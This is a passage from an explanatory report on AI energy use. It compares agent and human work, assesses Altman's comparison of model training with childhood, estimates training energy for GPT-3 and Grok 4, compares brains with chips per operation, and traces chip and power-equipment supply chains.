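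*WFDB-x* offers another, less convincing reason to think the estimate is too high. The developer spent about $160 on AI services for work that would have cost about $1,740 at Anthropic's list prices for tokens, and *WFDB-x* infers that the energy used per token is well below public estimates. But a subscription can cost less than the computing it pays for, so the price is weak evidence of how much electricity was used.

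No study yet seems to have measured an agent's electricity use and timed a skilled person on the same job, using the same tests for both and recording any supervision. Until one does, ratios comparing agents with people will depend on guesses about how long the person would have taken.

### Whether the person's energy use would fall

For a given boundary, an AI that needs one attempt has to save at least E/P of working time (t − h) to break even. The table gives this break-even time for a 150 Wh prompt. The laptop and desktop figures are the ones Tomlinson and colleagues used.

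| What counts for the person | Power | Time a 150 Wh prompt has to save |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | 20 W | 7.5 hours |
| Laptop | 75 W | 2 hours |
| Body | 100 W | 1.5 hours |
| Desktop computer | 200 W | 45 minutes |
| Household electricity, United States | 507 W | 18 minutes |
| Share of all US energy | 10,100 W | 54 seconds |

Only the laptop and desktop rows describe energy that a person would clearly stop using if they finished work early. Their brain and body would still need energy, the local hospital would still run, and heating at home might even increase. The two-hour figure for a laptop is therefore a better guide than the 54-second figure to whether an agent will reduce total energy use.

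Writing a short page of text with a chatbot can use much less energy than writing it without one. Writing 250 words unaided keeps a laptop on for 50 minutes and uses about 63 Wh. With a chatbot, the laptop uses about 14 Wh during a minute of prompting and ten minutes of checking, and generating the answer adds less than half a watt-hour. The user saves nearly 50 Wh if they then close the laptop.

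When an AI does a task at work, most people keep their laptop on and start another task, so their own energy use stays the same and the AI's adds to it. The extra work may well be worth it, and the energy per page or program may still fall, but total energy use rises. Ren and colleagues think models are unlikely to simply replace people and expect a mixture of human and AI work.

Even if an employer replaced a writer completely, the saving would be smaller than the whole-life figures suggest. The writer would stop commuting, and the employer might eventually need less office space, but the writer would still need food, a home and medical care, and would probably look for another job.

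An AI can also lead people to take on work that nobody would otherwise have done. The *WFDB-x* developer wanted the package in seven languages, but without agents he might have settled for one or two. If so, comparing the 260 kWh with a year of hand translation overstates the labour saved, because nobody would have done all that translation by hand. A fairer comparison is with the smaller project, which would have used less energy and produced less software.

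## Comparing the training of a model with the raising of a person

Most of the comparisons so far leave out the training a model needs, and the growing up and learning a person needs, before either can do a task.

### Altman's argument

Sam Altman compared training a model with raising a person at an event hosted by the newspaper The Indian Express in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026), his interviewer had mentioned claims that one ChatGPT query uses as much energy as charging a smartphone several times. Altman began his answer, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI energy efficiency comparisons 'unfair' bleats Sam Altman* (2026), by calling it unfair to compare the energy used to train a model with "how much it costs a human to do one inference query".

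Sam Altman said that training a human also takes energy, since it requires 20 years of life and all the food eaten in that time. He added that it took the evolution of 100 billion people, who learned to escape predators and do science. He thinks the fair comparison is between the energy a trained model and a person each use to answer a question, and that AI has "probably" already caught up on that measure. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage* that Altman accepted concern about AI's electricity use as fair and called for a rapid move to nuclear, wind and solar power.

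The fuller quotation shows that Altman's "caught up" referred only to the energy used per answer, after training, but Tom's Hardware took it to include childhood and evolution. Altman brought up childhood as a reason to leave training out of the comparison for both people and models. He never claimed that raising a person takes more energy than training a model.

In *Sam Altman Is Losing His Grip on Humanity* (2026), Matteo Wong of The Atlantic rejects even the narrower claim, saying that a brain uses much less energy than an efficient model on a simple query. Whether it does depends on how long the person thinks. A short chatbot answer uses about 0.3 Wh, which a 20 W brain uses in 54 seconds and a 100 W body in 11 seconds.

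Other critics objected to the comparison itself. Sridhar Vembu, chief scientist of the software company Zoho, said he didn't want to see technology equated with human beings. Johar, in *The Future of Being Human, Quietly Being Defined?*, accepts the accounting. He says a fair comparison is either between a trained model and a trained person, or between the total energy each requires, spread over its life. He worries that people will go from measuring both in the same units to valuing both by their output. That step doesn't follow from the arithmetic, and the energy used to raise a child doesn't measure the child's worth.

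### The energy of a childhood

Twenty years contain 175,200 hours. At 100 W, a body uses

100 W × 175,200 h ≈ 17.5 MWh

where a megawatt-hour (MWh) is 1,000 kWh. This is a little high, because small children eat less than adults. An American's share of all the energy the country uses, about 10,100 W, comes to roughly 1,770 MWh over the same period.

Training GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, took an estimated 1,287 MWh, a figure that *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) repeats. That is 73 times the energy needed to raise a child if we count only food, but 0.7 times if we count the child's share of the whole economy's energy use.

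GPT-3 is now history. Epoch AI has estimated the training energy of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. It multiplied 246 million hours of H100 use by the chip's 0.7 kW rating, by 2.03 for the other hardware, by a PUE of 1.2 and by 0.75, because training runs average about three-quarters of peak power:

246 million h × 0.7 kW × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 ≈ 315 GWh

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 used 310 GWh of electricity. The number of chip-hours is the weakest part of the estimate, because it relies on vague public statements by xAI and on assumptions about how much more computation Grok 4 took than Grok 3.

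| What we count for the child | Energy over 20 years | Childhoods equal to GPT-3's training | Childhoods equal to Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, 20 W | 3.5 MWh | 367 | 88,000 |
| Body, 100 W | 17.5 MWh | 73 | 17,700 |
| Body and decent living, 585 W | 102 MWh | 13 | 3,000 |
| Share of all US energy, 10,100 W | 1,770 MWh | 0.7 | 175 |

The last row again compares electricity with primary energy. Gas turbines seem to have supplied most of Grok 4's electricity. If they were 40% efficient, they burned about 775 GWh of fuel, which is as much primary energy as 440 American childhoods use.

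Critics also choose which energy to count. Planet Earth and Beyond's *Sam Altman Is Dangerously Brain-Dead* counts only the brain, which at 12 W uses 2.1 MWh in 20 years, and concludes that growing up takes 0.16% of the energy of training GPT-3. But this leaves out the energy used by the rest of the body, while the GPT-3 figure includes more than the energy used by the part of the chip that does the arithmetic.

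Training Grok 4 took as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year, according to Epoch AI's guide *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). That includes all the energy the economy uses on their behalf. If we count only the electricity used in their homes, the equivalent town would have about 70,000 people.

Grok 4's training took about 240 times as much energy as GPT-3's, while raising a child takes about as much food as it did in 2020. The newest models have probably widened the gap, since Ostrovsky reports that the power needed to train a leading model roughly doubles every year. But the laboratories haven't disclosed how much energy they used to train their 2026 models. Outsiders can't easily find out, because nondisclosure agreements usually prevent data centre employees and business partners from talking, as the Gizmodo article *Sam Altman* notes.

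### Charging for evolution

Including the 100 billion ancestors Altman mentions would add about 2.6 million TWh to the human side, if they lived for 30 years on average and used 100 W each. That is about 80 times the world's present yearly electricity use.

But language models learn from text that people wrote, and they run on machines that people invented. Tom's Hardware makes this point with an early electronic computer: "Aliens didn't provide the blueprints for ENIAC." If H is the energy behind this inheritance, C the energy of a childhood and T the energy of training, then charging H to both sides gives

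(H + C) − (H + T) = C − T

Adding the inheritance, H, to the totals for both the model and the person leaves the difference between them unchanged. It does change their ratio, because adding such a huge number to both makes almost any two totals look equal. Counting H only for the person makes the model look far better than it should.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a better argument for including evolution in the comparison that same month, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Models start from random weights, he said, whereas a baby's brain already has regions wired to its senses and muscles. He places training somewhere between human evolution and human learning, partly because models need trillions of tokens and people learn from far fewer words. Even a child who heard 200 words a minute, day and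 night for 20 years, would hear only 2.1 billion.

If Amodei is right, part of training does what evolution has already done for a child, so comparing the energy used in training with that used in childhood alone makes the model look less efficient than it is. But this doesn't justify leaving evolution out of the model's energy total, because its training text exists only because people with brains shaped by evolution wrote it.

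### Experiments and failed models

The 310 GWh covers only the training of the version of Grok 4 that xAI released. Developers also run small trials, generate artificial training data and train models they never release. Epoch AI compared spending on final training runs with total spending on research computing at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Final runs made up a minority of the spending at all three, and Ostrovsky puts the share at each company below 25%.

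If xAI followed the same pattern, and electricity use followed spending, developing Grok 4 took at least four times as much energy as its final run. That would be at least 1,240 GWh, or about the energy in the food that 71,000 people eat during childhood.

Attributing all of this energy to one model may overstate its share, since later models benefit from the same research. *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor*, a study of an Arabic language model, puts the whole project at 59 MWh, including research, but notes that the energy used for research and data could be divided among this and other projects.

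The Noor study also estimates that its six scientists' laptops and screens used about 0.6 MWh of electricity over six months. It doesn't count the energy used in their childhoods, which at 17.5 MWh each comes to 105 MWh, more than the whole project used. Only a share of that should be attributed to Noor, because the six had the rest of their careers to do other work. Six months is one-eightieth of a 40-year career, so a fair share is about 1.3 MWh. The energy used to train a model should likewise be spread over all the work the model does.

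### Spreading training over use

The paper that introduced GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), argued that we should consider how training costs spread over a model's lifetime. For one task, the energy is

E_task = E_use + kT / (q × D)

E_use is the energy used to run the model for the task, and T is the energy used in the final training run. k is the total development energy divided by T, q is the number of tasks the model does per day, and D is the number of days before a successor replaces it.

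The table shows the second term, the share of development energy, for a model with T = 310 GWh and k = 4. The numbers of answers are illustrative, since a calculation for Grok 4 would need xAI's own figures.

| Answers a day | Replaced after a year | Replaced after six months |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 34 Wh each | 68 Wh each |
| 1 billion | 3.4 Wh each | 6.8 Wh each |
| 10 billion | 0.34 Wh each | 0.68 Wh each |

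Running the model for a short answer takes a few tenths of a watt-hour, so most of the energy per answer comes from development unless the model answers an extremely large number of prompts. Giving ten times as many answers cuts each answer's share of the development energy to a tenth, and replacing the model twice as often doubles it. Ostrovsky estimates that a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot uses 0.6 Wh, including a share of development, which suggests that the most popular services are near the bottom of the table or use models that took less energy to develop.

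Running older models soon used as much energy as training them, if enough people used them. GPT-3 used about 0.4 kWh to generate 100 pages, so training it took as much energy as generating about 320 million pages. The Noor study cites a report that GPT-3 was producing 4.5 billion words a day in 2021. At 250 words a page, it would have generated 320 million pages in about 18 days. *Power Hungry Processing* (2023) made a similar calculation for four much smaller models, the BLOOMz family. Running them took as much energy as training and fine-tuning them only after between 205 million and 593 million uses.

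It seems fairer to divide training among tasks in proportion to the energy each task uses than to divide it equally among answers, which would assign a one-line reply as much training as an agent's afternoon of programming. It also seems fairer to do this for a whole company over a year, so that the total includes failed experiments and successor models.

Spending figures give a rough estimate of how much training adds to the energy of each task. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025. It estimates that the company spent $6.8 billion on computing in total, a figure reproduced by the investment blog Awesome Capital (2026). That leaves $2.7 billion for running models, so Anthropic spent about $1.50 on training for every dollar it spent on running them. If electricity use was proportional to spending, including training multiplies the energy of each task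 by 2.5. Hausfather's agents would then average about 320 W instead of 126 W. These figures cover only 2025, and the multiplier falls if use grows faster than research.

### Spreading a childhood over a life

A person's upbringing can serve a whole career. Forty years at 2,000 hours a year is 80,000 hours of work. If we divide the 17.5 MWh used in growing up among those hours, it adds 219 Wh to each. The body uses 100 Wh during the hour itself, so growing up accounts for more of the total than the work does.

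Unlike a person, though, a single model can serve millions of people at once. For its 1,240 GWh of development to average out to 219 Wh per hour of human work, a model would have to do 5.7 billion hours of such work before it is replaced. Over a single year, that is the work of 2.8 million full-time workers. This is within reach for the most popular models. ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026, according to Ostrovsky, and a model with that many users would have to do about six hours of work a year for each. A model with a million users would have to do 5,700 hours a year for each, which is almost three full-time jobs.

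These calculations attribute all the energy used in childhood to paid work. Critics have a fair objection to this, and it affects the numbers. One Foot Tsunami's *More Robotic Than the Robots* (2026) replies to Altman that "training humans" is "rather the point of our existence". Wong describes living as struggling, risking failure and sometimes wandering in search of beauty. A child learns to talk, make friends and look after other people, and will use all of these skills outside work too. If we instead spread the 17.5 MWh over every hour of 60 adult years, the figure is only 33 Wh per hour. The model with a billion users would then have to do about 37 hours of work a year for each of them.

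Knowing how much energy it takes to raise a person doesn't help anyone save energy. A company that cancels a training run saves the electricity, but a customer who asks a chatbot instead of a person saves none of the energy that went into raising that person. Using an existing model doesn't add to the energy already used to train it, but it can lead to more training later by helping to pay for the next model.

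## Comparing brains and chips operation by operation

A model in a busy data centre can use less energy per word than a speaker's brain, although papers on the physics of intelligence often assume that brains are far more energy-efficient than AI. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) and *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) both put the difference at orders of magnitude. Because energy per word depends on how fast someone talks, a finer comparison counts the smallest steps in each system, which are signals crossing between brain cells and multiplications and additions on a chip.

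### Counting the brain's operations

Neurons, the brain's signalling cells, communicate by firing short electrical pulses. Each pulse travels down a fibre to thousands of synapses, the junctions with other neurons. At each synapse, it makes the next neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. The strength of that effect is the synapse's weight, and the weights in an AI model are a simplified version of it.

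If N is the number of synapses, r the average number of firings a second and P the brain's power, then

synaptic events per joule = N × r / P

Olin-Ammentorp uses 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, 0.7 firings a second and 20 W. The lower count gives

10¹⁴ × 0.7 / 20 = 3.5 × 10¹²

or 3.5 trillion events per joule, and the higher count gives 35 trillion. (A watt is a joule a second, so "a second per watt" and "per joule" mean the same thing.) Each event therefore takes between 0.03 and 0.3 trillionths of a joule.

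The number of synapses and their average firing rate are both uncertain. Synapses are hard to count because they are visible only under an electron microscope and start to decay soon after death. Electrodes tend to pick up the most active neurons, so recordings can overstate the average firing rate. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, bases his estimate of the rate partly on the brain's energy supply. He cites a calculation by Lennie that an average of 1.8 firings a second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Carlsmith settles on 0.1 to 1 firings a second, which widens the range to between 0.5 trillion and 50 trillion events per joule.

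### The same count for chips

A chip's figure depends on how many bits it uses to store each number (its numerical precision), because numbers with fewer bits take less energy to move and multiply. The 16-bit chip figures in the table come from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), and the site figures come from Nvidia's plan for 40,000 Rubin chips on 100 MW.

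| | Precision | Trillion operations per joule | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | about 5 bits per synapse | 3.5–35 | Whole brain, one operation per synaptic event |
| Nvidia H100 | 16 bits | 1.4 | Chip only, at full speed |
| Meta MTIA | 16 bits | 2.1 | Chip only, at full speed |
| Rubin site | 16 bits | 1.6 | Whole site, at full speed |
| Rubin site | 8 bits | 7 | Whole site, at full speed |
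| Rubin site | 4 bits | 20 | Whole site, at full speed |

The chips fall short of the brain at 16 bits, but at 4 bits Rubin is well inside the brain's range. Olin-Ammentorp found a similar pattern among 170 AI accelerators. Most were below 3.5 trillion, but some that use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers approached or exceeded it. Low precision seems the fairer comparison. Most estimates in the studies Carlsmith reviews put a synapse at between a fraction of a bit and five bits, and he guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough to imitate one.

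The chip figures are still too high. A chip needs two operations to apply a weight, a multiplication and an addition, whereas the brain's count has one event per synapse. Counting each use of a weight once would halve every chip figure. Nvidia's figures also apply only if every chip runs at full speed, which may take more than 100 MW.

Chips in real use often do much less per joule. Cho and colleagues measured the energy use of a 27-billion-weight model on Nvidia's B200. At two operations per weight, each token takes about 54 billion operations. Reading a fresh input token used 0.034 joules, so the chip did 1.6 trillion operations per joule. Writing an output token used 3.5 joules, so it did only 0.015 trillion operations per joule, about a hundredth as many.

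A busy commercial service probably falls between the two. Epoch AI's estimate for a GPT-4o answer works out to about 0.1 trillion operations per joule, counting the energy used by the server and building. That is one thirty-fifth of the lower figure for the brain, though it could easily be off several-fold.

### How many operations the brain's work would take

The comparison treats a synaptic event as equal to an operation on a chip, but the two may not be equivalent. When a pulse reaches a synapse, the chance that the synapse releases its chemical messenger ranges from under 10% to over 90%. If it does, the effect on the next neuron rises and fades over some milliseconds. The same activity can also change the synapse's weight, which is part of how people learn, whereas a chip running a finished model doesn't change the model's weights.

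If those details matter to what a brain can do, imitating one synaptic event could take many operations. Carlsmith allows between 1 and 100. The case for one is that a neuron either fires or doesn't, so the computer only has to add the synapse's weight to a running total. The higher figure covers a published model that spends 40 operations on the way the signal fades, with some room to spare. His range for the brain is then

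(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses) × (0.1 to 1 firings a second) × (1 to 100 operations) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second

The computer also has to work out when each of roughly 10¹¹ neurons fires. The simplest rule, one operation per neuron every hundredth of a second, takes 10¹³ operations a second for the whole brain. A simplified model of a firing neuron takes about 10¹⁵. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations, a classic description of the currents through a neuron's membrane, take about 10¹⁷. Carlsmith thinks learning fits within the same range and that other kinds of signalling probably add little.

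Carlsmith also estimated the brain's computation from software that does a similar job. An image classifier with roughly human accuracy takes about a billion operations per picture, so classifying ten pictures a second, about as fast as people can recognise them, would take 10¹⁰ operations a second. The estimate matches this to the first visual area of the cortex, which holds perhaps 0.3% to 3% of the brain's neurons. Scaling up in proportion would put the whole brain at only about 10¹² operations a second. That is surely too low, because that area does much more than sort pictures into categories, and Carlsmith gives the method little weight.

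Other evidence suggests a much higher figure. One group trained a neural network to imitate a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron, and the network needed about ten million operations for each millisecond of activity. At that rate, imitating the whole brain would take 10²¹ operations a second. Either the network is far bigger than it needs to be, or neurons do more than the simple models capture.

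Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ operations a second is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He puts the chance that it would take more than 10²¹ at under 10%. He is estimating how much would be enough, not the minimum, and his estimates are limited by current neuroscience. Researchers have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations.

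His range is too wide to show whether brains or chips are more efficient. At the Rubin site's 8-bit figure of 7 trillion operations per joule, the low end of his range, 10¹³ operations a second, would take 1.4 W, far less than a brain uses. His central figure of 10¹⁵ would take about 140 W, and the high end, 10¹⁷, would take 14 kW.

Comparing storage gives yet another result. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain stores 59 to 590 terabytes, at 4.7 bits per synapse. A Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*, so matching the brain's storage would take about 200 to 2,000 chips, which would draw 0.5 to 5 MW at 2.5 kW each. Nobody knows how much of the brain's storage any particular skill needs, and today's models can do a lot with far less.

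### Where the energy goes

A chip's main difficulty is getting the weights to its arithmetic circuits. A Rubin can do 50 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second but load only 22 trillion bytes from memory, so it has to do about 2,300 operations for every byte it loads to run at full speed. A byte holds two 4-bit weights, and applying both to one token takes four operations. A chip that handles one token at a time therefore uses at most 0.2% of its arithmetic capacity. It would need to process about 570 tokens together to use all of it.

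This probably explains most of the hundredfold gap in Cho and colleagues' measurements, because a model processes many input tokens at once but generates output one token at a time.

Each synapse stores its weight where it uses it, so the brain doesn't have to move weights, but signals still have to travel between neurons. Levy and Calvert (2021) separate the energy used for computation from the energy used for communication in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*. The preprint, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, gives about 0.1 W for computation in the cortex and 3.5 W for long-distance communication. Dividing the brain's operations by 0.1 W instead of 20 W would greatly overstate its efficiency, just as counting only a chip's arithmetic circuits and ignoring its memory would overstate the chip's.

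Much of the remaining 16 W or so goes to the rest of the brain, to heat lost in turning sugar into a form that cells can use, and to keeping the cells alive. Pumps in a neuron's membrane have to keep moving charged particles in and out even when the neuron isn't firing. Simon Laughlin of Cambridge University told Richardson (2019) that the exact split is hard to establish and varies between brain areas. The fine blood vessels that supply the brain's energy have a total length of about 400 miles, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think* (2025).

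### Landauer's limit

Physics sets a minimum energy for one part of computing, which is erasing information. To erase a bit, a machine sets it to 0 whether it held a 0 or a 1. Two possible states become one, so the memory becomes more orderly, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to become at least as much less orderly by taking up heat. The least heat per bit is

E = k × T × ln 2

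where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, 300 K, this comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Physicists call it Landauer's limit. Takahashi and Hayashi express it the other way round, as 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule.

Brains and chips both use far more energy per operation than the Landauer limit, the minimum needed to erase one bit. A synaptic event uses 10 million to 100 million times that minimum, a 4-bit operation at the Rubin site about 17 million times, and a 16-bit operation on an H100 about 250 million times. Levy and Calvert similarly find that a neuron's computation falls short of the ideal bits per joule by a factor of 100 million.

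These ratios exaggerate how much chips could improve, because an ordinary arithmetic operation erases many bits as it runs. If a 16-bit operation erased 1,000 bits, an H100 would be at 250,000 times the limit instead of 250 million times.

Landauer's limit doesn't apply to reversible steps, which lose no information and so could be undone. Takahashi and Hayashi give the example of copying data into a blank memory, which can in principle release as little heat as you like. The machine has to release heat later, when it blanks the memory to use it again. A machine with an endless supply of blank memory could avoid this, but preparing that memory would take energy.

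Nor does the limit reveal how much energy a skill requires. Perrier writes the energy for a task as

E = F × N × k × T × ln 2

where N is the smallest number of bits the task has to erase and F is the extra factor that real hardware adds. Nobody knows N for writing a letter or fixing a program. To get a minimum energy for intelligence, Perrier has to assume that an agent's intelligence can be at most proportional to N, and he says that it is unclear how far this approach generalises.

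For the brain, the limit does give a ceiling of 6.7 × 10²¹ erasures a second, assuming 20 W at body temperature. Carlsmith cites a higher figure from Sandberg, 1.6 × 10²², but that figure assumes 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, less than half of what the formula gives at that temperature. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that matching the brain would take more operations than this kind of ceiling allows, though he doesn't consider the argument conclusive.

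### How fast chips are improving

Epoch AI found in 2024 that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips had improved by about 40% a year, which doubles it every two years. The table shows when a Rubin-like site would reach 35 trillion operations per joule, the higher figure for the brain, if its efficiency improved steadily from 2026.

| Yearly improvement | Starting from 7 trillion (8 bits) | Starting from 1.6 trillion (16 bits) |
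|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2031 | 2035 |
| 30% | 2032 | 2038 |
| 20% | 2035 | 2043 |

Olin-Ammentorp likewise expects the gap could close within about a decade. But the 16-bit column may be optimistic, because recent progress at that precision looks much slower than 40% a year. Nvidia's figures imply that each Rubin does about 4 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second. At its rated 1.8 to 2.3 kW, that is 1.7 to 2.2 trillion operations per joule, only 1.2 to 1.6 times as many as the H100, which came out in 2022. Growth of 40% a year would have made it about four times as many.

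Recent Nvidia chips have gained far more from shorter numbers. This can't go on for long, because the length of a 4-bit number can be halved only twice before it reaches a single bit, and models may lose accuracy well before that. Further gains would then have to come from better circuits, from moving less data or from models that need fewer operations. These projections also assume that chips run at full speed, so they are of little use for a chip that spends most of its time waiting for weights.

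### Why total use still rises

If computing grows by a factor g in a year and efficiency by a factor e, electricity use grows by g/e. The performance of the leading AI supercomputers has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2019, according to Epoch AI. With efficiency growing 1.4-fold, their power would grow by

2.5 / 1.4 ≈ 1.8

times a year and double roughly every 14 months. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports faster growth for single data centres, where the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

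Efficiency gains have still made a large difference. At 40% a year, they compound to about a factor of ten over seven years, so today's largest systems would need about ten times as much power at 2019 efficiency. In practice, nobody would have built most of them. Cheaper operations make it affordable to train bigger models and run agents for hours, so better chips are probably one reason total use has grown. It is hard to say how much of the growth they caused, because investment and demand rose over the same years.

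If efficiency improves by 40% a year, electricity use will level off only if the amount of computing grows by no more than 40% a year. A site that can't get more power can't exceed that limit. Elsewhere, growth depends on how much computing people are willing to pay for.

### Chips built more like brains

Neuromorphic chips copy some features of the brain. They typically keep weights close to the circuits that use them and do work only when a signal arrives, instead of updating every unit at every step. Perrier assumes that they would need less energy than GPUs to run the same algorithm, and that GPUs would need less than ordinary processors. He bases this ranking on how the chips work, not on measurements.

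The possible energy saving depends heavily on how many users share the GPU that the new chip replaces. If a GPU uses 50 joules to load a model's weights and another joule for each request, a neuromorphic chip that avoided only the loading would cut the energy for a single user from 51 joules to 1. If fifty users shared the GPU, it would cut the energy for each from 2 joules to 1. These chips therefore look most promising for robots, sensors and other devices that serve one user, and much less promising for the busy data centres that use most of AI's electricity. Olin-Ammentorp also sees the best opportunities outside data centres. He would rather neuromorphic research focus on cheap, dense memory and learning on the device than on faster multiplication, which the chip industry is already improving.

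Skipping unnecessary work could save energy too. Cerebras, which makes very large AI chips, claims that 50% to 98% of a model's multiplications on ordinary hardware are wasted, mostly because one of the numbers is zero. Avoiding them all would cut the arithmetic by a factor of 2 to 50. But Cerebras sells hardware designed to do this, and the energy saving would be much smaller wherever loading the weights uses most of the energy.

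Memory is the main obstacle. The fastest kind sits right beside a chip's arithmetic circuits and needs six transistors per bit. An H100 has 84 megabytes of it and 80 gigabytes of slower memory in the same package. Keeping all of a large model's weights in the fast kind would take a great many chips, and sending signals between them would use up some of the energy saved. Even Cerebras's chip, which takes up a whole silicon wafer, may need external memory.

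A fair test would run models of equal accuracy on a neuromorphic chip and a GPU, measure the power the whole server draws, and give the GPU as many requests as it can handle at once. A GPU that serves one request at a time is much easier to beat, since it may do only a hundredth of the operations per joule that it could.

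## Tracing the supply chain and the people behind an AI system

Chips that do more work per joule reduce the electricity an AI system needs, but the system still can't make them. It depends on factories, which depend in turn on mines, gas plants, machine makers and shipping routes in many countries. To judge how fragile any one of these inputs is, we can record four things about it:

1. how many suppliers it has, and how much each provides
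2. how long it takes to replace a supplier that fails
3. how much stock its users keep, measured in days of normal use
4. how many people it takes to produce, and what they have to know

With these we can estimate how long a shortage would last. Suppose one supplier provides a fraction f of what a factory uses. If that supplier fails, the others keep delivering, so S days of stock last S/f days. If finding a replacement takes R days, the factory runs short for

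R − S/f

days, or not at all if the result is zero or negative. Take a factory that buys 60% of a chemical from one company, keeps 90 days' stock and needs a year to approve a new supplier. Its stock would last 150 days, and it would then run short for 215.

Machines need slightly different treatment, because a factory doesn't use them up each day. If the only maker of a machine closed, its customers could keep using theirs until they ran out of spare parts.

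### From quartz to a finished server

The table gives a rough record for the main inputs. Companies seldom publish their stocks, so most shortages are hard to predict.

| Input | Suppliers | Time to replace a lost supplier | Stock | People and skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quartz for crucibles | Two companies in one US town provide most of it | Possibly years | Not published | Mining, purification |
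| Silicon wafers | Five companies make most of them | Years for a new plant | Not published | Crystal growing |
| Lithography machines for advanced chips | One company, ASML | No alternative today | The machines already in use | Optics, precision assembly, servicing |
| Advanced chip fabrication | Mostly TSMC | Years for a new factory | Not published | Process engineering |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three companies make nearly all of it | About 2 years for a new factory | About three weeks' supply of memory in early 2026 | Process engineering |
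| Packaging | TSMC and a few specialists | Not published | Not published | Precision assembly, testing |
| Servers | Many | Probably months | Varies | Assembly, testing |
| Gas turbines | Three companies lead | About 5 years | Few spares | Casting, machining, servicing |
| Large transformers | Many, with long waiting lists | 2–3 years | Few spares | Winding coils, testing |

The quartz is used for the crucibles in which wafer makers melt purified silicon, and doesn't become part of the chip. They heat the silicon to over 1,400°C, dip a seed crystal into it and slowly pull out a solid cylinder, which they slice into wafers. The American Ceramic Society explains that an impure crucible would contaminate the silicon, and that each crucible works only once. It says 70% to 90% of crucible-grade quartz comes from Spruce Pine, North Carolina. For high-purity quartz in general, the consultancy CRU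 attributes about 85% of shipments in 2023 to three companies, one of them Chinese.

Both Spruce Pine companies closed their mines on 26 September 2024 as Hurricane Helene approached. Floods then tore out more than 30 miles of the region's only railway line, according to *Semiconductor's Reliance on North Carolina* (2026), a newsletter from the investment firm Konvoy. The manufacturer Jabil warned at the time that nobody had given a date for reopening, but one of the two companies, The Quartz Corp, was confident that customers would not run short, and the concern soon passed.

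A permanent loss of supply from Spruce Pine would be much worse. TechSpot's *Two mines in North Carolina are the world's only producer* quotes a guess that major disruption would last a few years while other techniques were scaled up. CRU suggests it might take so long because finding deposits as good as Spruce Pine's is harder than adding processing plants. The replacement time therefore depends on both the material and what has gone wrong.

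Lithography machines then project circuit patterns onto the wafers. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines used for the most advanced chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of those chips, including Nvidia's. The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports that TSMC had 72.5% of worldwide sales by foundries, companies that make chips to other firms' designs. Samsung had 5.9%, China's SMIC 5.4%, UMC 3.9% and GlobalFoundries 3.2%.

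Five names make this market look safer than it is. One way to correct for unequal shares is to square each share, add the squares and divide 1 by the total:

1 / (0.725² + 0.059² + 0.054² + 0.039² + 0.032²) ≈ 1.9

The chip foundry market is about as concentrated as one with two equal suppliers. The supply of AI chips is even more concentrated, since UMC and GlobalFoundries don't make the most advanced chips. Samsung would have to expand its foundry sales twelvefold to replace TSMC.

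There is also little spare capacity, and a second supplier that is already full can't make up for the loss of the first. A commentator in UDN's *純晶圓代工 台積電連連稱霸！連續兩季拿下73%市占率* (2026) expects TSMC's factories to average 96% of capacity this year and reach 100% by the end of the year.

Packaging plants have to join the finished accelerator to stacks of high-bandwidth memory that sit beside it. The largest memory makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, are both based in South Korea, so a problem there can hold up accelerators that TSMC has already made in Taiwan. Server assembly is much easier to move, because many companies can do it.

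### From the power station to the port

A data centre with plenty of chips still needs transformers, which raise the voltage at the power station and lower it near the user. Average waits for large ones rose from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*. Power Magazine reports that by the second quarter of 2025, American buyers were waiting 128 weeks for a power transformer and 144 for the kind that connects a generator to the grid. In 2026 the IEA gave waits of two to three years, which suggests little has changed.

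The usual explanation for the long waits for transformers is rising demand. Wood Mackenzie's *Transformer troubles* estimates that US demand has grown by 116% for power transformers and 274% for generator transformers since 2019, and that the supply of power transformers falls 30% short of demand. If a generator's only transformer failed, the generator could stand idle for nearly three years, though it might be running again within weeks if its owner had a spare on site.

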